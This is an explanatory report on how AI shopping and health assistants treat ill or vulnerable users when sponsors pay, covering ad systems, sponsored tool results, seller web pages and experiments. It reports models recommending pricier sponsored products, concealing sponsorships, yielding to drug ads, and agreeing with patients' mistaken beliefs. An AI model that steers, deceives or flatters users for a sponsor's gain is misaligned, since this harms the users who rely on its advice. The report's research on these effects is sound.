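# How AI shopping and recommendation assistants treat ill and recovering people when someone pays for the sale

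## Patients, shopping assistants and who pays

A shopping assistant is an AI system that recommends products or services in conversation and may also order, book or pay for them. Some retailers run assistants built for this job, but a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot also does it when someone asks which blood pressure monitor to buy or which clinic to visit. The operator is the company that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions. It may have trained the model itself or license one from another company. Some of the operator's income can come from the businesses whose products the assistant recommends.

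Many of the people who ask these assistants for advice are ill, recovering, or looking after someone who is. Sellers have long looked for such customers. Now a customer can describe symptoms, get advice and receive an offer in one conversation, sometimes all with the same company.

### How many people ask about health

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January the company's figure was 230 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Microsoft counts questions rather than people. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports more than 50 million health questions a day across the company's consumer products, including Copilot and the search engine Bing. These are the companies' own figures, and they cover a broad range of questions.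 OpenAI's January count included "wellness" as well as health, so it may include requests for marathon training plans as well as questions about chemotherapy.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June. They report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22 percent to learn about treatments, and 18 percent to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing. Among those who use chatbots for health, 95 percent say the information is at least somewhat helpful.

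It is less clear who these users are. In the Pew survey, use rises with income, from 28 percent of lower-income adults to 48 percent of upper-income adults, and falls with age, to 17 percent of those 65 and over. KFF, a US health policy organisation, asked about use at least once a month and found about three in ten at every level of income and education. The age gap may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults 45 and older. So it would be wrong to assume the typical user is young, well off and basically healthy.

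Some people who ask AI for health advice never check the answer with a professional. A KFF poll found that 58 percent of people who had used AI for advice on physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 percent for mental health. Gallup found that 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, which it projects to about 14 million adults. If the assistant recommended a product in one of those conversations, the user may have bought it without a professional's advice.

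*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to sort more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Copilot in January. Nearly one in five concerned a personal symptom or condition, and one in seven of those was about somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Few questions were openly commercial. About 3 percent of the conversations were requests for help in finding or arranging care, and roughly two-fifths of those were searches for a nearby provider. Another 4 percent or so were about healthy eating, supplements and food safety. These figures probably understate how often a conversation creates an opening for a sale, because a question about a rash can end in a recommendation for a cream, and the analysis doesn't cover what users went on to do or buy.

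A serious diagnosis seems to increase patients' use of AI chatbots. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026) reports interviews with 20 patients, 12 of whom used AI more after the diagnosis than before. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for cancer patients in general. How this use affects patients remains mostly unstudied. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, describes current knowledge as "next to nothing".

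### What makes a patient vulnerable

A person is medically vulnerable when illness, treatment, recovery or caring for someone ill makes them easier to mislead or pressure, or makes a bad purchase more harmful. A nurse with kidney disease may see through a sales pitch better than most people do, but is still medically vulnerable because a supplement that a healthy buyer could take safely might damage their remaining kidney function.

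A survivor is a person living after a serious medical or traumatic event, such as cancer, an overdose, an eating disorder or violence. Survivors may be entirely well, but some of the pressures described below outlast the illness, and one mostly begins after treatment ends. There are few direct measurements of patients buying through assistants, so what follows is mostly reasoned from what illness is like.

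People compare fewer options when a decision feels urgent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health increase in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed, so people then have few alternatives to whatever the assistant proposes. Medical urgency is also often real. A shopper can ignore "offer ends tonight" on a sofa, but patients with some eye diseases can lose their sight if they wait, and they have no easy way to tell a true warning from a sales tactic.

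Pain and fatigue make careful buying harder. Comparing four products, reading the terms of a subscription and remembering to cancel it are small chores for a healthy person, but someone in the third month of chemotherapy may take the first option on the list because it is first. Pain can also make a small chance of relief seem worth almost any price.

Fear of recurrence begins when treatment ends. A cancer survivor with a new ache has to decide whether it means anything, usually weeks before the next appointment. In *Exploring young adult cancer survivors’ perspectives on generative AI chatbots*, participants described anxiety and unmet emotional needs, and they valued chatbots partly for reassurance between visits. Sellers of "preventive" products have an advantage with such buyers because it is nearly impossible to tell when the product isn't working. If the cancer doesn't return, the customer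 may well credit the product.

Patients also depend on experts because they often cannot judge the quality of medical care, even after receiving it. Economists call such things credence goods. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, a comment in a medical journal, argue that search engines at least gave people a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single fluent answer. That answer may also favor what the patient already believes. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ran 1,273 exam cases through simulated consultations, once with a neutral patient and once with a patient attached to a wrong explanation. With the biased patient, the accuracy of GPT-4o's final answers fell from 82.3 to 73.8 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64 to 25 percent, the rate expected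 from guessing among four options. These figures should not be applied to current assistants, because the models are old, the stronger ones held up better, and the simulated patients were unusually stubborn. Still, the study shows how a chatbot could agree with a patient misled by an advertisement instead of correcting them.

The last source is money already spent on care. As savings run down, each further loss hurts more. And people who have paid for six sessions of a treatment are reluctant to conclude that it does not work, which makes a seventh easier to sell. Cost also pushes people toward assistants. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that among recent users in a late-2025 Gallup survey, 27 percent did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 percent could not.

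People have long disagreed about whether vulnerability belongs to certain people or to certain moments. The older view in consumer policy, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls the "class-based approach", treats specific groups as inherently vulnerable. This approach is simple to apply because a company can look up an age or a diagnosis and add protections. But it protects some people who don't need it and misses others who do. A man ten years clear of cancer who wants running shoes needs no special care, while a healthy mother with a feverish baby at two in the morning does, even though she belongs to no listed group.

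Many bioethicists therefore treat vulnerability as something that depends on circumstances. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* describes the philosopher Florencia Luna's view that a person can have several layers of vulnerability, each tied to a particular context. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* adds the trigger, a condition that activates an existing risk. A history of breast cancer is a layer, and a newly swollen arm is a trigger. UK guidance for traders is similar. Business Companion's *Part 1. Types of vulnerability* says that any consumer can be situationally vulnerable and that firms should assess this case by case.

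OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* finds that online, vulnerability may now affect most consumers, if not all. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects to the philosophical version of this idea, that everyone is vulnerable because fragility is part of being human, on the grounds that a label that fits everybody does not help to identify who needs what. The situational view avoids that objection and seems to fit patients best, which is why the definition above describes a state. It is awkward for assistants, however, because the operator's system has to infer from the conversation that a user is frightened or exhausted, and the same inference would be valuable to anyone trying to sell that user something.

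### Where the money comes from

Users pay for some assistants by subscription. The other sources of income involve a business with something to sell to the patient or the patient's doctor.

- Advertisements beside answers. OpenAI began testing labelled ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and Google places ads within the AI summaries on its search pages, as Crossman and colleagues describe. An ad of this kind is one form of sponsored placement, meaning a product or service that appears, ranks higher or gets a mention because someone pays for it.
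- Affiliate commissions. Whoever supplied the link receives a payment when a user buys through it, commonly a percentage of the price.
- Assistants that belong to a retailer or clinic. Amazon gave members of One Medical, its chain of primary care clinics, a health chatbot in January 2026 and then announced it for all US customers, Healthcare Dive reported. The tool answers health questions, books appointments and manages medications, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*. An owner like this needs no outside advertiser, because it can profit from the visit or the order itself.
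- Fees for patient referrals. A clinic, treatment centre or telehealth company pays for each patient whom an intermediary sends to it. One admission can be worth thousands of dollars to a treatment centre, so the fee can be far larger than a commission on a product.
- Free clinical tools that run on drug advertising. OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, charges its users nothing and lives on advertising revenue, according to a JAMA article that EBSCO quotes in a critical commentary. EBSCO sells a rival product and has an interest in the criticism. The patient in this arrangement never sees the ad at all, only the prescription.

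The form of payment matters as much as the amount. When an advertiser pays per view or per click, the operator earns money for attracting attention, whether or not anybody buys. With a percentage commission, the operator earns money only on a sale, and earns more if the product is more expensive. With a referral fee, the operator earns money for sending the patient somewhere, even if the right advice was to stay at home.

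### Upselling, steering and dark patterns

Upselling means suggesting a more expensive, additional or recurring purchase that the user didn't ask for. This can help the user. For example, someone who wears a compression garment every day may well need a second one for when the first is in the wash, and a good shop assistant would mention it.

Steering means using ranking, wording, omission or ease of purchase to make a user more likely to choose one option. Some steering is unavoidable because every list has a first item. It becomes a concern when the assistant ranks options by how much the operator earns from them and the user takes the ranking for a judgement of quality.

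A dark pattern is a design that leads people into choices they would not make if informed and unpressured. Typical examples are a pre-ticked box and a subscription that takes one tap to start but a phone call to end. Sellers can use dark patterns to upsell or steer customers, but an open, accurate suggestion of a second garment is an upsell without a dark pattern.

### The two sleeves

In an invented case, a woman has finished treatment for breast cancer and her arm has begun to swell. She has lymphoedema, a build-up of fluid that surgery or radiotherapy to the lymph nodes can cause. She asks an assistant for a compression sleeve, a tight elastic garment that helps to control the swelling.

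Two compression sleeves suit a patient equally well, with the same fit, pressure and durability. One costs 45 dollars and pays the assistant's operator nothing. The other costs 90 dollars and pays the operator a 10 percent affiliate commission. If the assistant steers her to the more expensive sleeve, she loses 45 dollars, five times the 9 dollars the operator gains. The remaining 36 dollars go to the other businesses in the sale.

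If 1,000 women ask the same question and the commission shifts 200 of them to the more expensive sleeve, the operator earns an extra 1,800 dollars and the women spend an extra 9,000. None of them has an obvious reason to complain, because each has a sleeve that works. A uniform commission would not remove the problem, because at 10 percent on both sleeves the operator would still make 4.50 dollars more on the more expensive one.

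The seller of the 90-dollar sleeve also offers her a monthly subscription to a skin cream, which she did not ask for. This is an upsell, and it would become a dark pattern if the checkout added the cream unless she noticed and removed it. The seller also supplies a message about the swelling coming back, to be displayed next to the subscription. This is an emotional appeal, a sales message that works through fear, hope, guilt, shame or attachment instead of facts about the product. The message may be accurate, since lymphoedema does come back and a nurse might tell her so in nearly the same words. But the nurse would not be using it to sell a cream, and the message gives no reason to think that the cream prevents swelling.

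## How paid products reach an assistant's answer

The company that sells the 90-dollar sleeve has at least five ways to show it to the woman with lymphoedema. It can buy an advertisement below the answer, pay the operator to make the assistant favour the sleeve, or bid for a place inside the answer. It can pay commission to the owner of a shopping tool that the assistant consults. Or, without paying the operator or the tool's owner, it can publish a web page that the assistant uses as a source.

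She sees the same sleeve each time, but the cases differ in who along the way could find out that money helped put it there.

| Route | Who receives the money | Does the payment show in the model's input? | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advertising slot | The assistant's operator | Not by default | Yes, from the label |
| Instruction to favour a sponsor | The assistant's operator | Only if the instruction mentions it | Only if the answer mentions it |
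| Advertising inside the text | The assistant's operator | Depends on the design | Depends on the labelling |
| Results from an outside tool | Often the tool's operator | Only if the tool labels the item | Only if the answer repeats the label |
| Seller's web page as a source | Nobody connected with the assistant | There is no payment to show | Only by checking who runs the site |

Researchers have found separate ad slots, paid tool results and sellers' web pages in products people use today. The evidence on instructions to favour sponsors comes from experiments, and the auctions for space inside an answer, described below, are proposals.

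### The separate slot in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February. By 21 October the programme covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads, but Plus and Pro subscribers do not. The ad normally appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a label and the advertiser's name. OpenAI's rules keep ads away from conversations about personal health. Companies with health-related products still advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT, including WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

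EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system picks an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, and uses both to look up ads that might fit. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model trained for the purpose also processes the chat and selects possible ads. Filters remove ads that break a policy, have used up their budget or duplicate another ad. An auction tool, separate from the language model, determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. After the auction, the system can still drop an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

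According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, ChatGPT's ad selection system tracks what the user wants over several turns of a conversation. A budget mentioned early could therefore affect an ad ten messages later.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, lists the other signals, which include general location and language, the wording of the ad, the page it links to, and "context hints" in which advertisers describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system may also use past chats, saved memories and the ads the user has hidden or clicked. With personalisation off, it still uses the current chat. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never receive the conversations.

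Since the launch, OpenAI has become more explicit that money affects the ranking of ads. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would come first. The help page now lists both relevance and the advertisers' bids as factors. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls the method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If one seller bids 5 dollars with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids 3 dollars with a relevance of 0.8, the scores are 2.0 and 2.4. The second seller wins and pays 2.50 dollars, the smallest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

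Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum of 3 to 5 dollars a click. They can also set the system to optimize for sales or other actions on their own site while still paying by the click. That goal favors showing ads to people who are likely to buy.

OpenAI runs ads on separate systems from the chat model and presents this as the guarantee that ads do not influence answers. The ad system receives information from the conversation, but by default the model receives nothing from the ad system. The model can therefore neither adjust its wording to suit an ad below the reply nor correct the ad. If ChatGPT advises someone against a supplement and an ad for that supplement appears below the reply, nothing in the model's input would prompt a warning.

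Outsiders can confirm this separation only from what appears on the screen. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT's ads appear below the response, separate from the generated text. That layout does not prove that the answer is free of commercial influence, because a company could also shape its model through training or instructions before the system chooses any ad.

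A user can bring an ad into the conversation by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. The model can then read the ad and comment on it using information it has about the user, as MediaPost's *Simo* reported in February. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told the outlet that this would "reinforce neutrality". The feature could well help a patient who wants to know whether a product suits her condition. But it also adds the seller's claims to the model's input, and ChatGPT can draw on the exchange later if the user lets it refer to past chats. Just clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.

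When a user messages an advertiser, the advertiser receives whatever she writes to it, but not the rest of her chats. In September OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that people who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Everything such an agent writes is in effect advertising. A patient may tell it about her illness, giving the seller information that OpenAI says it would never pass on itself. OpenAI's *Ad policies* forbid ads that users could reasonably mistake for part of ChatGPT, but a sponsored agent that answers in fluent paragraphs may still be hard to tell apart from ChatGPT.

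Several other companies may be involved between the seller and the user. Agencies and advertising technology firms help with budgets, bids and the ads, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. The Information reports in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* that the advertising exchanges Magnite and PubMatic have signed deals to fill unused space. OpenAI's system still selects what appears. All these firms know the placement is paid, and users can see this from the label. However, the label may be visible only briefly, because in a format OpenAI is testing, the ad appears while ChatGPT generates an image and disappears when the image is ready.

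Other companies also sell this kind of space. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the summaries on its search pages, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December. Pouryousef and colleagues also list Microsoft's Copilot ads among the networks that place advertising in chat apps. OpenAI's description of its separate systems does not show how these other companies connect ads and answers.

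### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A system prompt is the set of instructions an operator gives the model before the conversation, and users normally don't see it. An operator with a sponsor can add a sentence to it, such as one telling the assistant to mention the 90-dollar sleeve first whenever someone asks about compression garments. This requires no auction or advertising software. A retailer can do the same for its own brand without a sponsor.

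The seller and the operator know about the payment, but the operator's instructions to the model may not reveal it. "Recommend this sleeve because its maker is our partner" shows a commercial motive, while "recommend this sleeve first" could just as well reflect a nurse's judgement. Given only the second instruction, the model could not reliably disclose the sponsorship even if the user asked about it directly.

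Models often comply with such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, and most recommended it. Pouryousef and colleagues report that models told to favour a sponsor can also conceal the sponsorship. The researchers wrote the prompts in these experiments, so the results do not show how many commercial assistants have such instructions. Outsiders have little chance of counting them while operators keep their system prompts private.

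### Advertising inside the text

An operator could also sell space within the answer. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai (2026) propose adding ads to those documents and running an auction for each passage of the answer.

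The software gives every document a relevance weight. Call the weight of the ordinary, unpaid content q₀ and the weight of advertiser i's ad qᵢ. The ad enters the auction only if the advertiser bids at least the reserve price

rᵢ = f(q₀) / qᵢ

where f(q₀) is the value that the platform places on the unpaid content, scaled to allow for how often people click. An ad's expected value is the chance of a click multiplied by what a click is worth to the advertiser, and Han and Dai assume that the chance of a click rises in proportion to relevance. If this expected value falls below the value of the unpaid content, the ad would lower the combined value of the passage, and the rule excludes it. The bar therefore rises when the unpaid content is good and when the ad is off the subject.

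For the woman with the swollen arm, suppose that ordinary guidance on lymphoedema has a weight of 0.5 and f(q₀) is $1. The expensive sleeve has a weight of 0.4, so its seller must bid at least $2.50 a click. The skin cream has a weight of 0.1, so its seller must bid at least $10. If both sellers bid $4, only the sleeve's ad gets in.

Once an ad has passed this test, its bid affects how often the model writes from it. After dropping the excluded ads, the software rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. The probability of choosing source i for the passage is then

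xᵢ = qᵢ exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(sⱼ/λ)

with these rescaled weights. For an ad, the score s is its weight multiplied by its bid. For the unpaid content, s is the rescaled value of that content. The setting λ limits how far money can pull the text away from relevance. With a very high λ only relevance counts, and the sleeve's ad would supply the passage 44 percent of the time. With λ at 1, the 4-dollar bid raises that to about 61 percent. The seller pays only if the ad appears and the user clicks, under a payment rule that makes an honest bid each advertiser's best strategy.

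In Han and Dai's experiments, their design earned more revenue per ad than an earlier one, and its answers were closer in meaning to the version without ads. That is an improvement on auctions that force an irrelevant ad into the text. But the rule trades relevance against money, so the cream's seller could still get in by bidding 10 dollars. A clinic whose treatment costs thousands could afford to bid far more than that for one click. Similarity in meaning is also a weak test of medical quality, since a false claim about lymphoedema may closely resemble a true one. The calculation also leaves out the extra 45 dollars the woman would spend on the sleeve.

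*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. The model first writes a complete answer without ads, and the platform then places finished ads between passages without changing the wording of either. Because the ads exist in advance, the platform can screen them for deceptive claims, and it can mark each one clearly.

Advertisers in this design bid beforehand on broad categories such as hotels or food. For each gap in the answer, the platform estimates the probability that each category fits, multiplies each advertiser's bids by those probabilities and adds up the results, so advertisers never need to see the user's question. Xu and colleagues argue that designs in which advertisers bid on each query or passage typically expose what the user wrote, which would be serious for someone asking about a relapse.

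Their auction still maximises the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, without counting the benefit to the user. The screening and the label protect the user, but only if the operator does them properly. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 65 percent called ads in chatbot responses unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. Many worried that they would fail to notice hidden ads.

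### Paid results from outside tools

An assistant often fetches prices or product listings from another company's software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for these requests. A company runs a server that describes its tools and the information each one needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the request, perhaps "compression sleeve, medium". The server sends back a list, which becomes part of the model's input, and the model uses it to write its answer.

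The company behind the server can put a paid product on that list or attach an affiliate link to an ordinary one. The company knows it may earn a commission, but the assistant's operator may not know this and may earn nothing. The user depends on the server to label the product or link and on the assistant to repeat that label in its answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues carried out the first large census of such advertising in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 were open and listed what they offered. They sent made-up queries to tools that only read information, and used language models with a common set of rules to confirm which results were ads. They found evidence of advertising at 579 of the open addresses, or 0.57 percent. In most cases the evidence was in the server's description of itself, and only 226 returned ads in response to the queries. After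 correcting for candidates they had not checked, the researchers estimated that closer to 500 returned ads.

Ads are rare in this channel, but they are poorly labelled. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 30 percent named the advertiser. About 42 percent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, which also included the reason for showing the ad and the commercial relationship behind it. A model that receives an unlabelled affiliate link has little information to distinguish it from an ordinary search result.

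For 64.9 percent of the links, the address did not show where the user would end up, mostly because it led first to a redirect on the server company's own site. Ordinary ad blockers are little help, since the main public list of advertising addresses matched only 4.5 percent of the links.

The companies running the servers inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, although 173 advertising networks now offer to place ads with AI agents. Most of the ads these companies inserted were unlabelled affiliate links. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that any standard has to reach every server because the companies insert most of the ads themselves. Regulators therefore could not fix the labelling by dealing with only a few networks.

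Many of the tools also adapt the ads to the query. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads had an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for instance by asking to buy the item online, lowered it by 0.40. Each tool labelled its ads the same way whatever the query. A patient who moves from asking how a compression sleeve works to asking where to buy one could therefore get different paid links, labelled no more clearly.

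The census covered only servers that leave some public trace, and almost 160,000 of the endpoints it found sit behind a login. It counted every server equally, so 0.57 percent of servers does not mean 0.57 percent of shopping answers. One popular tool could account for more of those answers than thousands of obscure ones. The researchers clicked no links, to avoid charging advertisers, so they did not confirm that anyone was paid. They could not work out who had inserted about two-fifths of the ads they tried to trace. The census did not single out health products, and it examined only the servers' replies, so it does not show how often a label remains in the answer the user reads.

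Using a tool can also send information about the user to the owner of the tool's server. The model writes the request from the conversation and may include more than the tool needs. A search for "sleeve for swelling after breast cancer surgery" reveals part of the user's medical history, even if the user never clicks on anything.

### Sellers' web pages as sources

A seller can get its product into an assistant's answer without paying anyone connected with the assistant. When a chatbot searches the web, a clinic's marketing page may rank well enough to become one of its sources. The clinic has paid only for the page and perhaps for its prominence in search results.

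Jeremy Snyder, a health scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, led a study of how often this happens with stem cell treatments. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in a BMJ journal. The researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as whether stem cells are good for autism. They ran 540 queries across London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and collected 5,025 links from the responses.

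For-profit businesses selling treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4 percent of the links, or nearly 1,200. Research institutions supplied 49.1 percent, and government and other public bodies only 3.7 percent, with large differences between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Share of links going to for-profit treatment providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
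| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These are shares of links, not recommendations, and an answer can cite a clinic's page while still describing the treatment as unproven. The questions mentioned stem cells, so pages from companies that sell them were bound to match. But all six chatbots got the same questions, and their shares ranged from under 1 percent to more than half. This suggests that heavy reliance on clinics isn't inevitable and that much depends on how each system finds and filters its sources.

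Some of the links seem to result from deliberate search manipulation. About 17 percent of the for-profit links went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had created pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A parent who asked about stem cells could end up on the website of a business selling a different treatment.

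Believing such pages can be harmful. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* describes patients who suffered serious complications after receiving unapproved stem cell products, and others who lost large sums after misleading marketing. Those cases concern online marketing in general, and the Simon Fraser study did not track anyone who went to a clinic after using a chatbot.

Snyder describes the typical response as a statement of fact with "a little link to a supporting source that appears reputable". A reader can open the link and check who runs the site, but has to think to do it. Advertising rules help little because the assistant's operator has not sold an ad. OpenAI would not place a clinic's ad beside a parent's questions about a child's autism, but the clinic's web page can still appear as a source in the answer, without a sponsored label.

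## How sponsorship changes what models recommend

Researchers have used two methods to test how much payment changes an assistant's answer. Some put an advertisement in the model's input next to a patient's question, which has produced direct evidence about medicines. Others used a system prompt to tell the model to favour a sponsor, then recorded what it recommended. Those tests have mostly covered flights and loans, so applying their results to patients takes some care.

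### A drug advertisement before the question

The main health experiment is *Ad-verse Effects*, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. It is a paired test, which runs the same request twice and changes only one thing. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received the cases either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The team analysed 258,559 responses.

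In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's account of the study, Jeannot (2026) adds that the models were the February 2026 versions. In the main experiment, they had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of responses without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it, a net change of about one response in eight. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from zero to 100 percent. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, an established heart failure drug.

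The effect varied widely by developer. All three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while the three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The overall average therefore describes few of the models well. The Claude results also suggest that an advertisement can be in a model's input without changing its recommendations, though the experiment does not explain why this happened with these three.

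In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9 percent mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot reports that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 percent in other answers. Some of that gap would be expected even without copying, because any answer that recommends a drug will list its benefits, and so will an advertisement. The models' stated confidence did not change, so it would not warn a reader.

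The advertisements often shifted the models' recommendations between clinically appropriate treatments, and did not clearly push them towards unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety in these cases, but it makes the influence hard to catch, because a doctor who checks the answer against a guideline will find nothing wrong. Two appropriate drugs can still differ in price and side effects. The researchers did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health.

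Each conversation contained one advertisement and one question, and the team did not test specialised medical tools. Comparing an advertisement with no advertisement also doesn't show whether the sales message itself caused the effect, since any paragraph about dapagliflozin, paid or unpaid, might have had a similar one.

### Why the position of the advertisement matters

Other research makes that possibility plausible. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes experiments in which models did the same task with and without extra material that gave them no good reason to change their answer. Accounts of failures made all the models tested more cautious, and accounts of reliable performance made them less cautious. Online opinions also moved the models' preferences towards the writers' views. A drug advertisement is partly an account of reliable performance, so it could also make models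 less cautious.

A language model generates each word of its answer from all the text in its input, and it doesn't process advertising separately. The label "sponsored" is part of that text, and it may or may not reduce the effect of the words that follow.

By default, the ads below ChatGPT's replies are not included in that input, so the Mount Sinai result does not show that they change what ChatGPT recommends. They may still influence readers, but the experiment did not measure that.

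The result is more relevant when promotional text reaches the model, for instance through a shopping tool or a web search. This text is often unlabeled, so the model has even less reason to discount it than in the experiment.

### Seven conflicts of interest

An operator can also tell the model directly which products to promote. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied this with 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They began with seven ways in which the company's interest can conflict with the user's. They drew these from US advertising law and from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. All seven could arise for the woman with lymphoedema:

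- The assistant recommends the 90-dollar sleeve over an equally good one at 45 dollars, because its seller is a sponsor.
- She asks to buy the 45-dollar sleeve, and the assistant brings up the other one.
- It compares the two, but uses lies or flattering language about the sponsored sleeve.
- It doesn't tell her that the seller is a sponsor.
- It leaves out a drawback of the sponsored sleeve, such as the price.
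- She asks how to put the sleeve on, and it refers her to a sponsor's paid fitting service when it could simply explain.
- It recommends a sponsored product that is likely to harm her.

Wu and colleagues tested the first five with airline tickets. The model acted as an assistant on a booking website. In the system prompt, the researchers asked it to prioritize three sponsoring airlines. They picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that airlines' reputations would not distort the results. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model was given two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699.

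Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results. Unlike the Mount Sinai team, the researchers did not repeat the test without the sponsor. They instead assumed that an unbiased adviser would nearly always choose the cheaper flight, which seems fair when the other costs about twice as much.

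The models had room to refuse the operator's request, and some refused far more often than others, so they were not just following instructions as a human travel agent might. The researchers also tried adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. Telling a model to put the customer first is therefore not a dependable safeguard, even when the operator means it.

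### Differences by income

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to apparently well-off users in 64.1 percent of trials and to apparently poorer users in 48.6 percent. The researchers signalled income through occupation, for example by describing one user as a neurosurgeon and another as a fast-food worker.

The trips differed too. The well-off users were going to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the poorer ones had urgent problems at work or at home, such as a relative whose care arrangements had fallen through. So the models may have been responding to need as well as to income. The experiment had no user with both money and an urgent problem, such as a wealthy woman with a frightening diagnosis.

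Models recommended the expensive flight to well-off users 17.5 percentage points more often when they reasoned before answering than when they did not. For poorer users, the rate fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error. Reasoning therefore did not protect all users, although Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning never recommended the expensive flight to a well-off user.

In another test, the researchers told the models how much money the user had. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4 percent of the time. When the user could afford neither flight, they recommended the expensive one 31.5 percent of the time, even though buying it would have left the user deeper in debt.

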